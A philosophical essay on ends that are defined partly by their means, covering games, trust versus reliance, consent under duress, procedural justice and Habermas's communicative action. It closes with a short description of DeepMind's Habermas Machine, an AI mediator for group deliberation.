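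Spontaneity is less straightforward because the word has two senses. It can mean an easy, unselfconscious manner, which trying prevents much as trying to sleep prevents sleep, though someone may acquire the manner by practising until she stops thinking about it. But people also call a remark spontaneous because the speaker did not plan it. In that sense a rehearsed remark is not spontaneous, however natural it sounds, so rehearsal is an excluded means. Being defeated by effort and being partly defined by the means are therefore separate properties, and an end may have either, both or neither.

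| | Describable without the means | Not describable without the means |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming at it works | A lit room | A sonata, a win at golf |
| Aiming at it gets in the way | Sleep | An unplanned remark |

Games can combine the two. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, distinguishes people who play to win from "striving players", who take up an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. He played racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment, and he argues that it would make sense for him to refuse free lessons that would leave them unevenly matched. But during a game, a striving player has to put the purpose of struggling out of mind and try to win. Otherwise it would be reasonable to keep postponing victory to prolong the struggle. The ten-year-old son of one of Nguyen's friends did something like this at Monopoly. Whenever his father was about to lose, the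 boy gave him cash so that he could bankrupt him again.

The need to forget why one is playing is psychological, and a less distractible player might not have it. But trying to win is part of struggling to win. This is why a party game such as Twister works only if people try to stay upright, even when everybody agrees that collapsing is the best part.

### Splitting the end into a state and a restriction

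A sceptic may suspect that an internal end is just an external state with a restriction on how to reach it. Winning at golf, for example, would be getting the ball into the holes using only strokes of a club.

Suits examines ends of this form in *What Is a Game?*. Professor Snooze has fallen asleep under a man-eating plant, next to a sign telling people to keep off the grass. An ordinary rescuer has two separate ends, saving Snooze and obeying the sign, and could achieve either without the other. He runs across the lawn because saving Snooze matters more. A second rescuer's only end is to save Snooze without walking on the grass. If he crosses the lawn, he fails to achieve that end even if he saves Snooze. Suits observes that having this end would make the rescue look like a game.

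Suits then changes the story so that a Professor Threat is about to murder Snooze, and the rescuer has a pistol but refuses to kill. The rescuer's end is to save Snooze without killing anyone. This end has the same two-part form, but the rescue is not a game, because the rescuer has a reason to obey the rule apart from the activity that the rule makes possible. Suits concludes that rules and ends can be inseparable in moral action too.

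The sceptic's analysis fits golf, but it leaves the means internal to winning, because the second half of a full description of the end still mentions them. Nor does it show that golfers want a ball in a hole and put up with a restriction. Suits makes the point in *The Elements of Sport* with a dialogue between Smith, who is going from A to C to hear a concert, and Jones, who is racing Robinson to C under a rule against passing through B. Smith wants the rule repealed. Jones opposes this because he has no particular interest in being at C; he wants to get there without going through B. Nguyen describes the same attitude in people playing a board game, who care intensely about green tokens for an evening and then shovel them into a plastic bag. In contrast, the rescuer who tramples the lawn still gets most of what he wanted.

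Some philosophers doubt that the analysis should include this state, even for sport. *Rethinking the notion of prelusory goal* proposes that people's aim before they play is simply to have a sporting event to take part in or enjoy. Suits had already listed taking part among a runner's purposes, but he regarded it as a goal of life rather than of the game, and treated crossing the finish line as the elementary goal.

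Mathematics, which The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* also takes as an example, is a harder case. Sometimes people do want a separate state, as when an engineer only needs to know that a theorem is true and can rely on a trustworthy report. A mathematician might want the same knowledge plus a proof, which looks like a state and a restriction on how it is reached. But in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more than a thousand cases, and many mathematicians who accepted the theorem were still dissatisfied because they wanted to understand why it was true. One cannot describe that understanding without including the reasoning, although a person may get it by reading someone else's proof. The sceptic could require the proof to be illuminating, but then the restriction contains what the mathematicians wanted and the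 state adds very little.

It is difficult even to say what the state would be in the case of friendship. MacIntyre describes four friends, one of whom dies in obscure circumstances. Another, A, finds out how he died, tells B the truth and lies to C, who discovers the lie. MacIntyre claims that A can no longer say he has the same friendship with both. Suppose the sceptic defines the state as A and C enjoying each other's company and wishing each other well, and adds the restriction that neither lies to the other. Two friendly colleagues may meet these conditions without being friends. Wishing someone well, in the sense that matters to a friend, also includes being disposed to treat him in certain ways, so the description of the state already includes means.

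The restriction is no easier to state. MacIntyre allows that A may have lied to spare C pain. Such a lie makes a difference to the friendship but need not end it, and no list of forbidden acts would settle which lies end a friendship. Golf can have such a list because its players need to agree on one before they start. If the sceptic instead chose an end that really is separate, such as C's being content, and moved the affection and the honesty into the restriction, the restriction would have to describe the whole friendship, since even a stranger could want C to be content.

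## Trust, and why some ways of producing it produce something else

Trust seems to depend on how it comes about. Suppose the neighbour agrees to the fence, the homeowner pays the builder $800, and the neighbour promises to give her half next month. She may count on getting the money because she thinks he keeps his word, or because her brother has threatened to break his windows if he doesn't pay. She expects the same $400 in either case, but if she is counting only on the threat, it would be odd to say that she trusts her neighbour.

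### Reliance and betrayal

The philosopher Richard Holton says that to rely on someone to do something is to "work the supposition that she will do it" into one's plans. Many philosophers think trust is reliance with something added. Annette Baier distinguished the two in 1986, writing that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down", whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. Her example is Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

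*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later philosophers ignored the phrase "let down" and wrote only of betrayal. The milder phrase is useful because so much trust concerns small things. A neighbour who promises to water the plants and forgets has let someone down, but calling this a betrayal would be melodramatic.

Holton noticed that a trickster relies on his victim without trusting her. If she does not act as he planned, he may be disappointed, but she has not betrayed him. Holton concluded that trust is reliance from the "participant stance", the attitude people take towards those they hold responsible and can therefore resent or thank. Cogley doubts that this distinguishes trust from the trickster's reliance. He gives the example of the financier Bernard Madoff, who did not trust the people he defrauded. A swindler can still regard his victims as responsible adults, and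 even resent one who asks awkward questions.

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, suggests a narrower account. Someone who intends to go to a lecture at noon expects to be there because the topic looks interesting, not because she has studied her own habits. Similarly, a person who trusts someone bases her expectation on his own reasons for acting, above all the fact that someone is counting on him, and takes his competence and good will for granted. Hieronymi calls this suggestion sketchy, but it explains why Kant's neighbours were not trusting him. He did not know they were counting on his walk, so their reliance could not be one of his reasons for taking it.

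### Why payment and threats yield only reliance

If some account along these lines is right, there is a short argument that certain ways of trying to produce trust produce something else:

1. To trust someone to do something is to count on his good will, or on his being moved by the fact that one is counting on him.
2. Payment, threats and complete monitoring secure the behaviour whether or not he has any good will.
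3. So someone who expects the behaviour only because of these measures is not counting on his good will.
4. So what these measures secure is reliance, not trust.

On this view, a full description of trust has to mention what the trusting person is counting on. An expectation based on a threat is a different attitude from an equally confident one based on good will, whereas a room being lit is the same state whether the light comes from a candle or a lamp.

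The word "only" in the third step matters because parents can pay a babysitter and also trust her. The money explains why she comes, but it doesn't ensure that she will comfort the baby when nobody is watching. For that, the parents depend on her good will. With cameras in every room, they would depend on it much less. On Baier's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people who monitor and constrain others, and give them no chance to prove themselves trustworthy, may rely on them but do not trust them.

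### Trusting because it would be useful

Hieronymi argues that a person cannot trust the members of her team for the reason that trusting them would make the team work better. On Hieronymi's account, fully trusting a colleague to finish a report by Friday includes believing that he will, and people can base a belief only on what they take to bear on its truth. The benefit to the team has no bearing on whether he will finish on time. If the person finds the benefit convincing, she will conclude that it would be good to trust him. She may then want to trust him, or act as if she did, without yet trusting him.

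Hieronymi imagines a man and a woman who arrange to have dinner and plan an event. The woman learns that the man's friends are celebrating that evening at his favourite restaurant. She doubts that he will keep the appointment, but decides to go anyway. When he arrives and hears about this, he is more concerned about her doubt than impressed by her decision to "trust" him.

Holton thinks that people can decide to trust without believing. In a drama class, a student may fall backwards with her eyes closed, hoping the others will catch her but very unsure that they will. Hieronymi calls this *entrusting*, putting something of value in another person's hands despite doubt. She accepts that people often call it trust, and traces the disagreement to two ways of measuring trust. Someone who tells an important secret to an unreliable friend trusts him a great deal if trust is measured by how much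 she risks being betrayed, but hardly at all if it is measured by her confidence in him. Hieronymi's conclusion holds only if confidence is the right measure.

Hieronymi's argument does not by itself show that trust is an end with internal means, since trust might, like sleep, merely be hard to bring about by trying. She also allows that people can cause themselves to believe things indirectly, although a rational person will lose such a belief once she recognises that its cause was unrelated to its truth. The case for an internal relation depends on what trust is based on.

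### Trust as a belief about interests

The political scientist Russell Hardin treated incentives as an ordinary way of producing trust. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes the central passage from his *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). On his account, the homeowner trusts her neighbour because she thinks it is in his interest to take her interests seriously. It is in his interest because he wants their relationship to continue, perhaps so that he can borrow her ladder next year. Hardin says the neighbour's interests then "encapsulate" hers.

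Trust is therefore a belief about another person's incentives. The homeowner can give herself reason to trust her neighbour by making him want to stay on good terms with her, perhaps by offering to look after his dog every summer. The offer is a means to trust as a switch is a means to light. The account also explains why people who are cautious with strangers trust shopkeepers who depend on their regular business.

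But on Hardin's account, not every incentive is a means to trust. The brother's threat gives the neighbour an interest in paying, but no interest in continuing the relationship, so Hardin can agree with Baier that the threat doesn't produce trust. They disagree about a neighbour who pays only because he wants to keep borrowing the ladder. Hardin would say the homeowner can trust this man, but anyone who thinks trust requires good will would say she is only relying on his need for a ladder.

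Some philosophers deny that what Hardin describes is trust. Farrell's *Trust, Distrust, and Power* reports Lawrence Becker's objection that trust of this kind is ultimately indistinguishable from knowledge and power. Farrell replies that Becker considerably over-simplifies. Hardin can certainly distinguish some cases. A jailer knows that his prisoner will stay in the cell and has power over him, but does not trust him in Hardin's sense, because the prisoner has no interest in taking the jailer's interests seriously.

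Hardin's account has more difficulty with a neighbour who pays for his half of the fence the day before he emigrates, although he will never need anything from the homeowner again. It seems she could have trusted him to pay. Hardin calls encapsulated interest one of the most important and commonplace reasons for thinking someone trustworthy, which leaves room for other reasons. But if the homeowner can trust her neighbour for another reason, trust cannot simply be the belief that his interests encapsulate hers.

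### A game in which nobody trusts

Game theory shows what happens when people have neither good will nor a continuing relationship. Suppose the homeowner has not yet paid the builder. The fence costs $800 and is worth $600 to each neighbour. She can pay for it and hope her neighbour gives her $400, or do without. No court will enforce his promise, the two will never deal with each other again, and each cares only about their own gain.

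| What happens | Homeowner's gain | Neighbour's gain |
|---|---|---|
| She does not pay the builder | $0 | $0 |
| She pays the builder and he pays his half | $200 | $200 |
| She pays the builder and he pays nothing | −$200 | $600 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting with the last decision and working back. If she has paid the builder, the neighbour gains $600 by keeping his money and $200 by paying his half, so he keeps it. She can foresee this, so she does not pay the builder, because paying would lose her $200. Each of them ends up $200 worse off than if she had paid and he had kept his promise. If she were unsure whether he would pay his half, the risk would be worth taking only if she thought him more than 50 per cent likely to do so.

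Martin Hollis discusses a longer game of this kind in *Trust Within Reason* (1998). Wheeler (2008) summarises Hollis's puzzle as the idea that trust "works in practice but not in theory". In Hollis's fable of the Enlightenment Trail, retold in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 157*, Adam and Eve walk a path with several inns. The last inn, the Triumph of Reason, is the best place to end up, but Adam and Eve each have chances to stop earlier.

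An example with four inns and invented values shows why Adam and Eve never reach the last inn, the Triumph of Reason. Adam decides whether to stop at the first inn, Eve at the second and Adam at the third. If neither stops, they reach the fourth.

| Inn | Who can stop there | Value to Adam | Value to Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Adam | 1 | 0 |
| Second | Eve | 0 | 2 |
| Third | Adam | 3 | 1 |
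| Triumph of Reason | Nobody | 2 | 4 |

Adam would stop at the third inn, because 3 is better than 2. Eve expects this, so she would stop at the second inn and get 2 instead of 1. Adam expects that too, so he stops at the first inn and gets 1 instead of 0, although both would have preferred the Triumph of Reason.

Game theorists call this a centipede game. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 158* credits the economist Robert Rosenthal with devising it in 1981. It explains that the argument assumes common knowledge of rationality, which means that each player is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Even a modest doubt can change the result. If Eve thinks there is a probability *p* that Adam will walk past the third inn, walking on is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to her, which exceeds 2 when *p* is above one third.

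Hollis concludes that if "rational" means egocentric and instrumental, rational people cannot trust each other. He proposes a richer notion of reason, based on reciprocity and the pursuit of the common good. But the calculation supports a weaker conclusion, because it depends on the players being selfish as well as instrumentally rational. If breaking a promise made the neighbour feel as bad as losing $500, keeping his money would be worth only $100 to him, so he would pay his half, and the homeowner could safely pay the builder. Both would still be taking suitable means to their ends. This example doesn't settle whether a penalty for guilt captures what keeping one's word means to someone.

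Selfish players can also cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose the neighbours share a similar job every year, and she will never pay first again if he once fails to pay. If he always pays, he gains $200 a year. If he cheats, he gains $600 once and nothing afterwards. Let *δ* be the probability, each year, of another job the next year. His expected total from always paying is 200/(1 − *δ*) dollars, which is at least $600 when *δ* is at least two thirds, so a selfish neighbour will then pay. Reputation can have the same effect if other people on the street would hear that he had cheated and refuse to deal with him. But if both neighbours know which job will be the last, he will cheat on that one, so she will not pay for it. He then has nothing to lose by cheating on the job before, so she will not pay for that one either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job, back to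 the first year.

Repeated play gives a precise form to Hardin's idea that people take each other's interests into account because they value the relationship. It also suggests a way to tell which kind of expectation the homeowner has. Suppose she hears that her neighbour will soon move away. This gives her a reason not to pay the builder if she was counting on her neighbour's wish for future cooperation, but it is irrelevant if she was counting on him to keep his word. Hardin could say that she ought to trust him less after hearing the news. Those who distinguish trust from reliance would say that, if she does, she was only relying on him.

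### Experiments on forced trust and control

Economists have tested how people respond to such situations. In outcome-based models, players care only about who ends up with what, while in intention-based models they also care about what the other player meant. If only outcomes mattered, a second mover would behave the same way whether the first mover chose to trust him or had no choice.

McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003), in *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, compared these two situations. In their involuntary game, first movers had to make the trusting move. *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable* reports essentially the same pattern in their results as in a similar experiment, in which 21 of 33 second movers (64 per cent) cooperated after the first mover had trusted them. In a dictator game, where the other player makes no decision, 8 of 24 (33 per cent) cooperated.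 The gap of 30 percentage points is large, but the groups were small, so the figures are compatible with a true difference of about 5 to 55 points.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied control rather than forced trust. A principal could set a minimum before an agent chose how much to do for the principal. Most agents did less when the principal set one. When asked how control felt, most of those who had reacted negatively said they took it as a signal of distrust.

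The effect on the principal's payoff depended on the level of control, and an invented example shows one possible reason. Suppose seven out of ten agents would give 30 if left free, the other three would give nothing, and all ten would give only the minimum if controlled. The average is 21 without control, 10 with a minimum of 10, and 25 with a minimum of 25.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) repeated the low and medium control treatments three times with 364 subjects and reported that their results "largely conflict with those of the original study" because the hidden costs were mostly small. In an expanded 2012 version with four repetitions, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues instead wrote that they "largely confirm the existence of hidden costs of control". FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The Hidden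 Costs of Control*, records the outcome as mixed. The 2010 and 2012 conclusions are compatible if control does discourage people, but usually not by much.

When a threat of punishment makes people less cooperative, they may resent the distrust it shows, or they may be responding to a change in what each choice costs. Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2005), in *When Punishment Fails*, note that researchers have blamed both intentions and incentives, and they designed an investment game to separate the two. Kosfeld and Falk's minimum is less ambiguous, because an agent who would have given 30 can still give 30, at the same cost, when the minimum is 10.

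These experiments are evidence that at least some people care how a situation arose, not only who gets what. They cannot show that trust is partly defined by what it is based on. The forced first move would not be an act of trust even if every second mover rewarded it as generously as a voluntary one. The results on control concern how much agents do for their principals, which one can measure without mentioning trust. If a principal wants more work and imposing a minimum makes agents do less, control is an ineffective means to an external end, and Hardin could accept all of these results.

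### Trust built on purpose

Parents often trust children to make them trustworthy, a practice philosophers call therapeutic trust. This seems to show that people can use trust as a tool. In one of Hieronymi's examples, a parent lends a teenager the car both to avoid another trip to the soccer field and to encourage trust between them. McLeod (2020) explains in *Notes to Trust* that if trust is not voluntary, the parent needs some evidence that the teenager will prove trustworthy, though a little may be enough.

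Faulkner observes in *The Practical Rationality of Trust* that "trusting" can describe either an attitude or an action. Handing over the keys is an action, and the parent can do it for any reason. Suppose she is only fairly confident that her son will drive carefully. On Hieronymi's account, she trusts him only to that extent, and her hope of improving him gives her another reason to lend him the car without increasing her trust. Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, disputes Hieronymi's account of how therapeutic trust relates to ordinary trust. He distinguishes two kinds of therapeutic trust and derives each from a different competence in trusting.

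Now suppose a year has passed, the son has always driven carefully, and his mother no longer worries when he takes the car. She is counting on his sense of responsibility. Lending him the keys helped to cause this trust, but we can describe the trust without mentioning the keys, and she might have come to trust him by letting him look after his sister instead. So her plan, which worked, was an external means to trust.

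Even payment can work in this way. If she had given him $10 for each careful journey, stopped after six months and found that he was just as careful, she would have had good reason to trust him. While she was counting only on the $10, she was relying on him. The argument about payment and threats therefore supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. It excludes trust that is based on a payment or a threat, but it doesn't exclude trust that began with one. (Agreement may be different, since a yes given under threat seems defective from the start.)

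Monitoring can also lead to trust, depending on what the son knows. If he knows about the tracker in the car, his mother learns little about how he would drive without it. If she hides the tracker, she may get good evidence that he is trustworthy, but she isn't trusting him while she watches, and he may feel betrayed if he finds it.

He may also object to the plan itself. Hieronymi points out that someone may feel somewhat distrusted if he learns that another person confided in him to build trust, despite her doubts about him. He may welcome the chance to earn her trust if he thinks her doubts are reasonable, but resent the attempt as high-handed if he thinks they are unreasonable.

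## Legitimate agreement, and why its history matters

Trust that begins with a payment can later stop depending on it, but an agreement is tied more closely to its origins, because people make it at a particular time and in a particular way. Suppose the homeowner's file could hold either of two forms. On both, the neighbour has signed for the same fence at the same price, and the signatures are indistinguishable. He signed the first after reading the plan and thinking it over, and the second while the homeowner's brother stood behind him with a crowbar. Only the first form seems to record a legitimate agreement, meaning one that the neighbour ought to keep.

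### What defeats consent

Contract law gives judges more than two ways to treat a doubtful signature. If someone seizes the neighbour's hand and drags the pen across the paper, the neighbour has made no contract, and lawyers call the supposed contract void. Section 174 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, covers this rare case. The official comment, quoted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, describes the victim as "a mere mechanical instrument". A forged signature fails for a similar reason, because the neighbour did nothing that could count as agreeing.

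A man who signs a contract to avoid a beating has still decided to sign it. Under the rules in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016), the contract is voidable, meaning it stands unless he cancels it. He can cancel only if the threat was improper, it induced him to sign, and he had no reasonable alternative. A buyer who pays extra because a supplier threatens to hold back a shipment cannot cancel if another firm was selling identical goods. But a timid victim does not have to show that a braver person would also have given in.

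Textbooks disagree about where force ends and threats begin. LibreTexts' *Duress and Undue Influence* counts a threat of bodily harm as physical duress, which makes the contract void, whereas an Oxford University Press video on English law explains that even a gun to the head makes a contract only voidable. The difference matters because the victim of a voidable contract may choose to keep it, as Open Casebook's *Defenses* points out. If the price of timber doubles after the neighbour signs, he may want to keep the contract to get a fence at the old price, but if the contract were void, the homeowner could back out too.

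The table gives the usual result in common-law countries for several ways of getting the neighbour's name on the form, though details vary from place to place.

| What happened | Usual result |
|---|---|
| The assistant forged his signature | No agreement |
| The homeowner told him the form was a receipt for a parcel | Usually no agreement |
| Her brother threatened him | Voidable |
| She lied that the fence would not shade his vegetables | Voidable |
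| The nephew who runs his affairs abused that position to make him sign (undue influence) | Voidable |
| He has dementia and could not follow the plan (incapacity) | Usually voidable |
| He bargained badly and is paying more than half | Binding, though perhaps unfair |

Unfairness, in the last row, concerns the terms, which anyone can read on the form, while every other row concerns something the form does not show. Either kind of problem can occur without the other. For example, the brother might threaten the neighbour into accepting a fence that costs him nothing.

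Her brother's threat may get the homeowner a contract, but the neighbour can cancel it. If she wants a contract that the neighbour is not free to cancel, threats cannot be the means of getting it. The law lets him confirm the contract once he is out of danger, but then it binds him because he confirmed it freely.

### Habermas on convincing and influencing

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas offered a reason why a threat cannot produce agreement in the full sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his description of the salons in his 1962 study of the public sphere already contains an ideal of inclusive critical discussion, free of social and economic pressures. Habermas (1984) built a theory of rationality around such discussion in *The Theory of Communicative Action*.

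He distinguishes strategic action from communicative action, which is oriented to reaching understanding. Someone who acts strategically treats another person's decision as one more thing to influence, perhaps by a threat, a reward or a careful choice of what to mention. In communicative action, people make claims that others can challenge. When the homeowner proposes the fence, she claims or implies that the facts are as she describes them, that her proposal is right by norms she and her neighbour share, and that she means what she says. Her neighbour can ask whether the fence follows the boundary, whether it is fair to block his light, and whether she really intends to pay half, and she then has to answer with reasons. Both kinds of action are goal-directed, and people who act communicatively still pursue their own aims.

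His argument about influence runs roughly as follows:

1. An agreement rests on a conviction that the parties share.
2. Someone who recognises that a threat or other outside influence made him say yes does not regard his yes as the expression of such a conviction.
3. So what the influence produced cannot count as an agreement for him, even if an observer would record one.

The second step applies only to influence that the person recognises. If the homeowner lies about the shade and the neighbour believes her, he thinks he has agreed. To cover this case, we have to add that he would no longer regard his yes as well founded if he knew how she had obtained it. That is plausible for a lie about something he cares about, but less so for a trivial one, such as a false compliment on his roses. The law likewise usually disregards lies that made no difference.

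In *Understanding as an Aim and Aims of Understanding*, Michael Baurmann (1985) denies that the two kinds of action exclude each other. He gives the example of a man who will build his house only if his neighbour agrees. The builder has an end and must find means to it, such as the arguments most likely to persuade this neighbour. If they don't work, he drops them, although they are as valid as before. Baurmann thinks Habermas confuses purposive action with "aim-fixated" action, which pursues one isolated goal regardless of anything else the agent values. A builder who cares about the environment can be just as purposive as one who doesn't, but his end is more complicated, a house that does no ecological harm. Similarly, Baurmann says, one can describe the end of someone who seeks consent as getting what he wants "within the framework of interpersonal relationships".

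Baurmann is right that one can seek agreement purposively, as the homeowner does when she chooses between a letter and a telephone call, but it does not follow that the agreement is external to the way she gets it. His redescribed end is also ambiguous. He mentions that a builder who ignores his neighbours risks ostracism and the loss of their respect. If that is what worries the builder, a deception that nobody discovers will serve him as well as an honest conversation. If he wants his neighbours actually to agree, the deception fails as soon as he carries it out. Baurmann concedes that someone who values consent above everything else is not a good model of purposive action.

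### Bargaining under pressure

Bargaining is awkward for Habermas because people apply pressure openly, do not expect to convince each other, and still make agreements that almost everyone accepts. *Consensus and Power* (2002) describes the rational choice theory view that people's preferences are given and any reasons they exchange are conditional offers, such as "I'll pay $450 if you pay $350."

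At the earlier figures ($800 for a fence worth $600 to each neighbour), both gain if the homeowner's share is anything between $200 and $600. If they settle on $450, it may be because she wants the fence up before her puppy arrives and her neighbour can wait, not because he has convinced her that $450 is the right amount. Now suppose she announces that without a fence she will build a concrete wall, which would cost him $300 in lost light. He would then be better off accepting any share below $900, so she could make him pay for the whole fence and give her nearly $100 as well.

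In later work, Habermas answers this by separating consensus, which everyone accepts for the same reasons, from compromise, which the parties may accept for different reasons. Goodnight's *Predicaments of Communication, Argument, and Power* likewise treats the norms of bargaining separately from those of moral and political argument. For Habermas, the bargaining behind a compromise must follow a procedure that all the parties could accept and that gives them comparable chances to influence each other. Reasons still play a role, but they support the procedure rather than the price of the fence. Accepting this answer also means giving up the claim that outside influence always defeats an agreement, since a fair compromise involves plenty of it.

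The same behaviour can belong to either kind of action. Mamo observes in *Habermas, AI, and more* that books on dispute resolution present listening and empathy both as preconditions of mutual understanding and as techniques for satisfying interests efficiently. A homeowner who listens patiently because she read in a manual that it lowers the price may still learn why her neighbour objects.

The same difficulty arises in law with threats to do something lawful. Times Travel, a small family-owned agency, depended on selling tickets for Pakistan International Airlines. According to the UK Supreme Court's case summary of *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), many agents were claiming unpaid commission in 2012 when the airline lawfully ended their contracts. It offered Times Travel a new contract that waived these claims. Times Travel signed, and sued two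 years later. The High Court found economic duress, but Times Travel lost in the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. According to Travers Smith's *Lawful Act Economic Duress*, the Supreme Court confirmed that a lawful threat can amount to duress but cited only two sets of circumstances in which it may. Blackmail is the familiar example. vLex's *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress?* quotes Lord Atkin's remark that a person who threatens to do something lawful often has to justify "not the threat, but the demand".

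Kostritsky's *Stepping Out of the Morass of Duress Cases* distinguishes two theories of what makes a threat coercive. One holds that duress overbears the victim's will. But a man with a gun to his head wants very much to sign, and chooses sensibly, as Times Travel may also have done. The other compares the threat with a moral baseline, roughly what the victim was entitled to expect if he refused. On that theory, the threat with the crowbar is coercive because the neighbour is entitled to be left uninjured, and the threat to build the concrete wall is coercive only if he is entitled to his light. So a complete account of what went on in the neighbour's mind would not show whether he made a legitimate agreement, because that also depends on his rights.

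### Three kinds of procedural justice

Even if history matters to agreements, it doesn't matter in the same way to every result people reach by a procedure. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) separates three cases by whether there is a standard for the right result independent of the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to meet it.

In perfect procedural justice, there is such a standard and a procedure guaranteed to satisfy it. Rawls's example is a cake that several people want to divide equally. One of them cuts it and takes the last piece. If four people share it and he cuts pieces of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, he will be left with 10. Only by cutting four equal pieces can he be sure of 25. (Rawls assumes that he cuts accurately and wants as much cake as he can get.)

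A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The standard is that the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. No rules of evidence can guarantee this, so a court may follow every rule and still convict an innocent man.

In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for a fair result. The result is fair because people actually followed a fair procedure. Rawls's example is a series of fair bets. Suppose three friends start with $100 each and finish with $210, $90 and nothing. If they bet voluntarily, at fair odds and without cheating, this distribution is fair, as any other reached that way would have been. If one of them instead took the money from the others' coats, that friend could not defend the result by saying that fair bets could have produced it, because fair bets could have produced almost any distribution.

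Only pure procedural justice makes the procedure internal to the result. One can check that four slices of cake are equal by weighing them, without knowing who cut them, and a verdict is correct if it matches what the defendant did, even if the jury tossed a coin. But one cannot explain why $210 in winnings is fair without mentioning the bets. The explanation must also include that the bets were voluntary and honest, which means ruling out the conditions that defeat consent.

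The fence combines two of the three. Whether it is good enough to stand up in a storm does not depend on their discussion, though discussion may reveal the answer. But only their bargaining makes $450, rather than $430, the right share for the homeowner to pay.

Robert Nozick applied the same thought to the distribution of property. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he contrasts historical principles of justice, under which the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about, with end-state principles, under which it depends only on the pattern of holdings. Under an end-state principle, a world in which you have ten and I have five is exactly as just as one in which I have ten and you have five. In his best-known example, people start with whatever distribution the reader thinks just, and a million of them each willingly pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain,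 who ends up with $250,000. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust if the old one was just and everyone moved to it by choice. G. A. Cohen replied that the spectators may not have considered how much power they were giving Chamberlain, and that their children, who will live with the result, did not choose it.

Nozick also agrees with Rawls that a merely possible history does not make a holding just. A thief's victims could have given him their money as presents, but this does not entitle him to keep it. The two disagree about which history matters. Nozick requires each transfer to be just. Rawls asks whether the background institutions are just, and thinks it a mistake to judge every transaction in isolation. Someone can therefore accept that fair shares depend on their history without accepting Nozick's opposition to redistributive taxes.

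### Legitimacy as a useful proxy

A utilitarian rejects this picture of distribution, as Rawls acknowledges. For her, the best distribution is the one that produces the most satisfaction overall, and institutions are more or less imperfect ways of reaching it. Sadurski (1984) makes a related argument about law, that what people call legal justice is either social justice applied to legal rules and decisions or not a matter of justice at all. Richard Arneson argues that democracy, too, is just only insofar as it tends to produce just results.

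On this view, consent matters because it is good evidence. The neighbour usually knows best whether a fence suits him, and a rule that people must ask him protects him from those who guess wrong. Suppose a project that suits him is worth $200 to him, one that doesn't costs him $300, and an assistant who forges his signature guesses correctly 80 per cent of the time. He gains an average of 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 300 = $100 from each forgery. If the assistant asks him instead, and he refuses only the projects that don't suit him, he gains an average of 0.8 × 200 = $160, which is $60 more.

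If the assistant guesses correctly 99 per cent of the time, forgery gives the neighbour an average of $195 and asking gives him $198. If the conversation takes up more than $3 worth of his time, he is better off not being asked. A defender of the proxy view can point to other harms, such as people losing confidence in signatures if forgeries come to light, and can favour a strict rule against forgery because forgers overestimate their accuracy. But these reasons all weaken as the guesses improve and the secret becomes safer, while someone who thinks agreement matters in itself has a reason against forgery that stays the same.

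The two sides therefore disagree most clearly about a forged agreement that everyone would have accepted. Both can say that the neighbour never agreed, since he never considered the plan. But a defender of the proxy view has to hold that, apart from the risks the forger took and the effects on everyone's habits, nothing of value is missing. On this view, if the neighbour is furious when he finds out, his anger is a further harm or a mistake. An opponent has to hold that something is missing even if the neighbour gets exactly the fence he would have chosen and never finds out. The opponent might say that the decision was the neighbour's to make, but he cannot support this only by pointing out that people who lose such decisions tend to end up with bad fences, because then he would be defending the proxy view.

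Hypothetical consent does matter in some cases. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because he would have wanted it, but she relies on this because she can't ask him, whereas the neighbour was at home and could have been asked. Rawls's theory derives principles of justice from what people would choose in an imagined situation, and Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Rawls can accept this and still use the imagined choice to argue that the principles are reasonable.

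Habermas's own test for moral norms also contains a "could". In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) asks whether everyone could will a norm from each person's perspective, and he wants all those concerned to take part in a discussion to find out. One reason he gives elsewhere is that participants can correct other people's distorted ideas of their interests. This is a good reason for asking them, but a defender of the proxy view could also give it.

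### The Habermas Machine

These arguments can be tested in practice on an artificial mediator named after Habermas, which was developed at Google DeepMind to help groups write statements about social and political questions (Tessler and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). Each participant writes down an opinion. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how far each participant would endorse each draft. A social choice function, which turns individual rankings into a group choice, then selects a statement. The participants criticise it and the system revises it. The researchers improved the system over several rounds of data collection, using examples and a learned reward, "with the goal of maximizing group approval ratings".

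In experiments with 5,734 participants, Tessler and colleagues found that people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at about 56 per cent to 44. Groups became less divided after using the system, but groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not.

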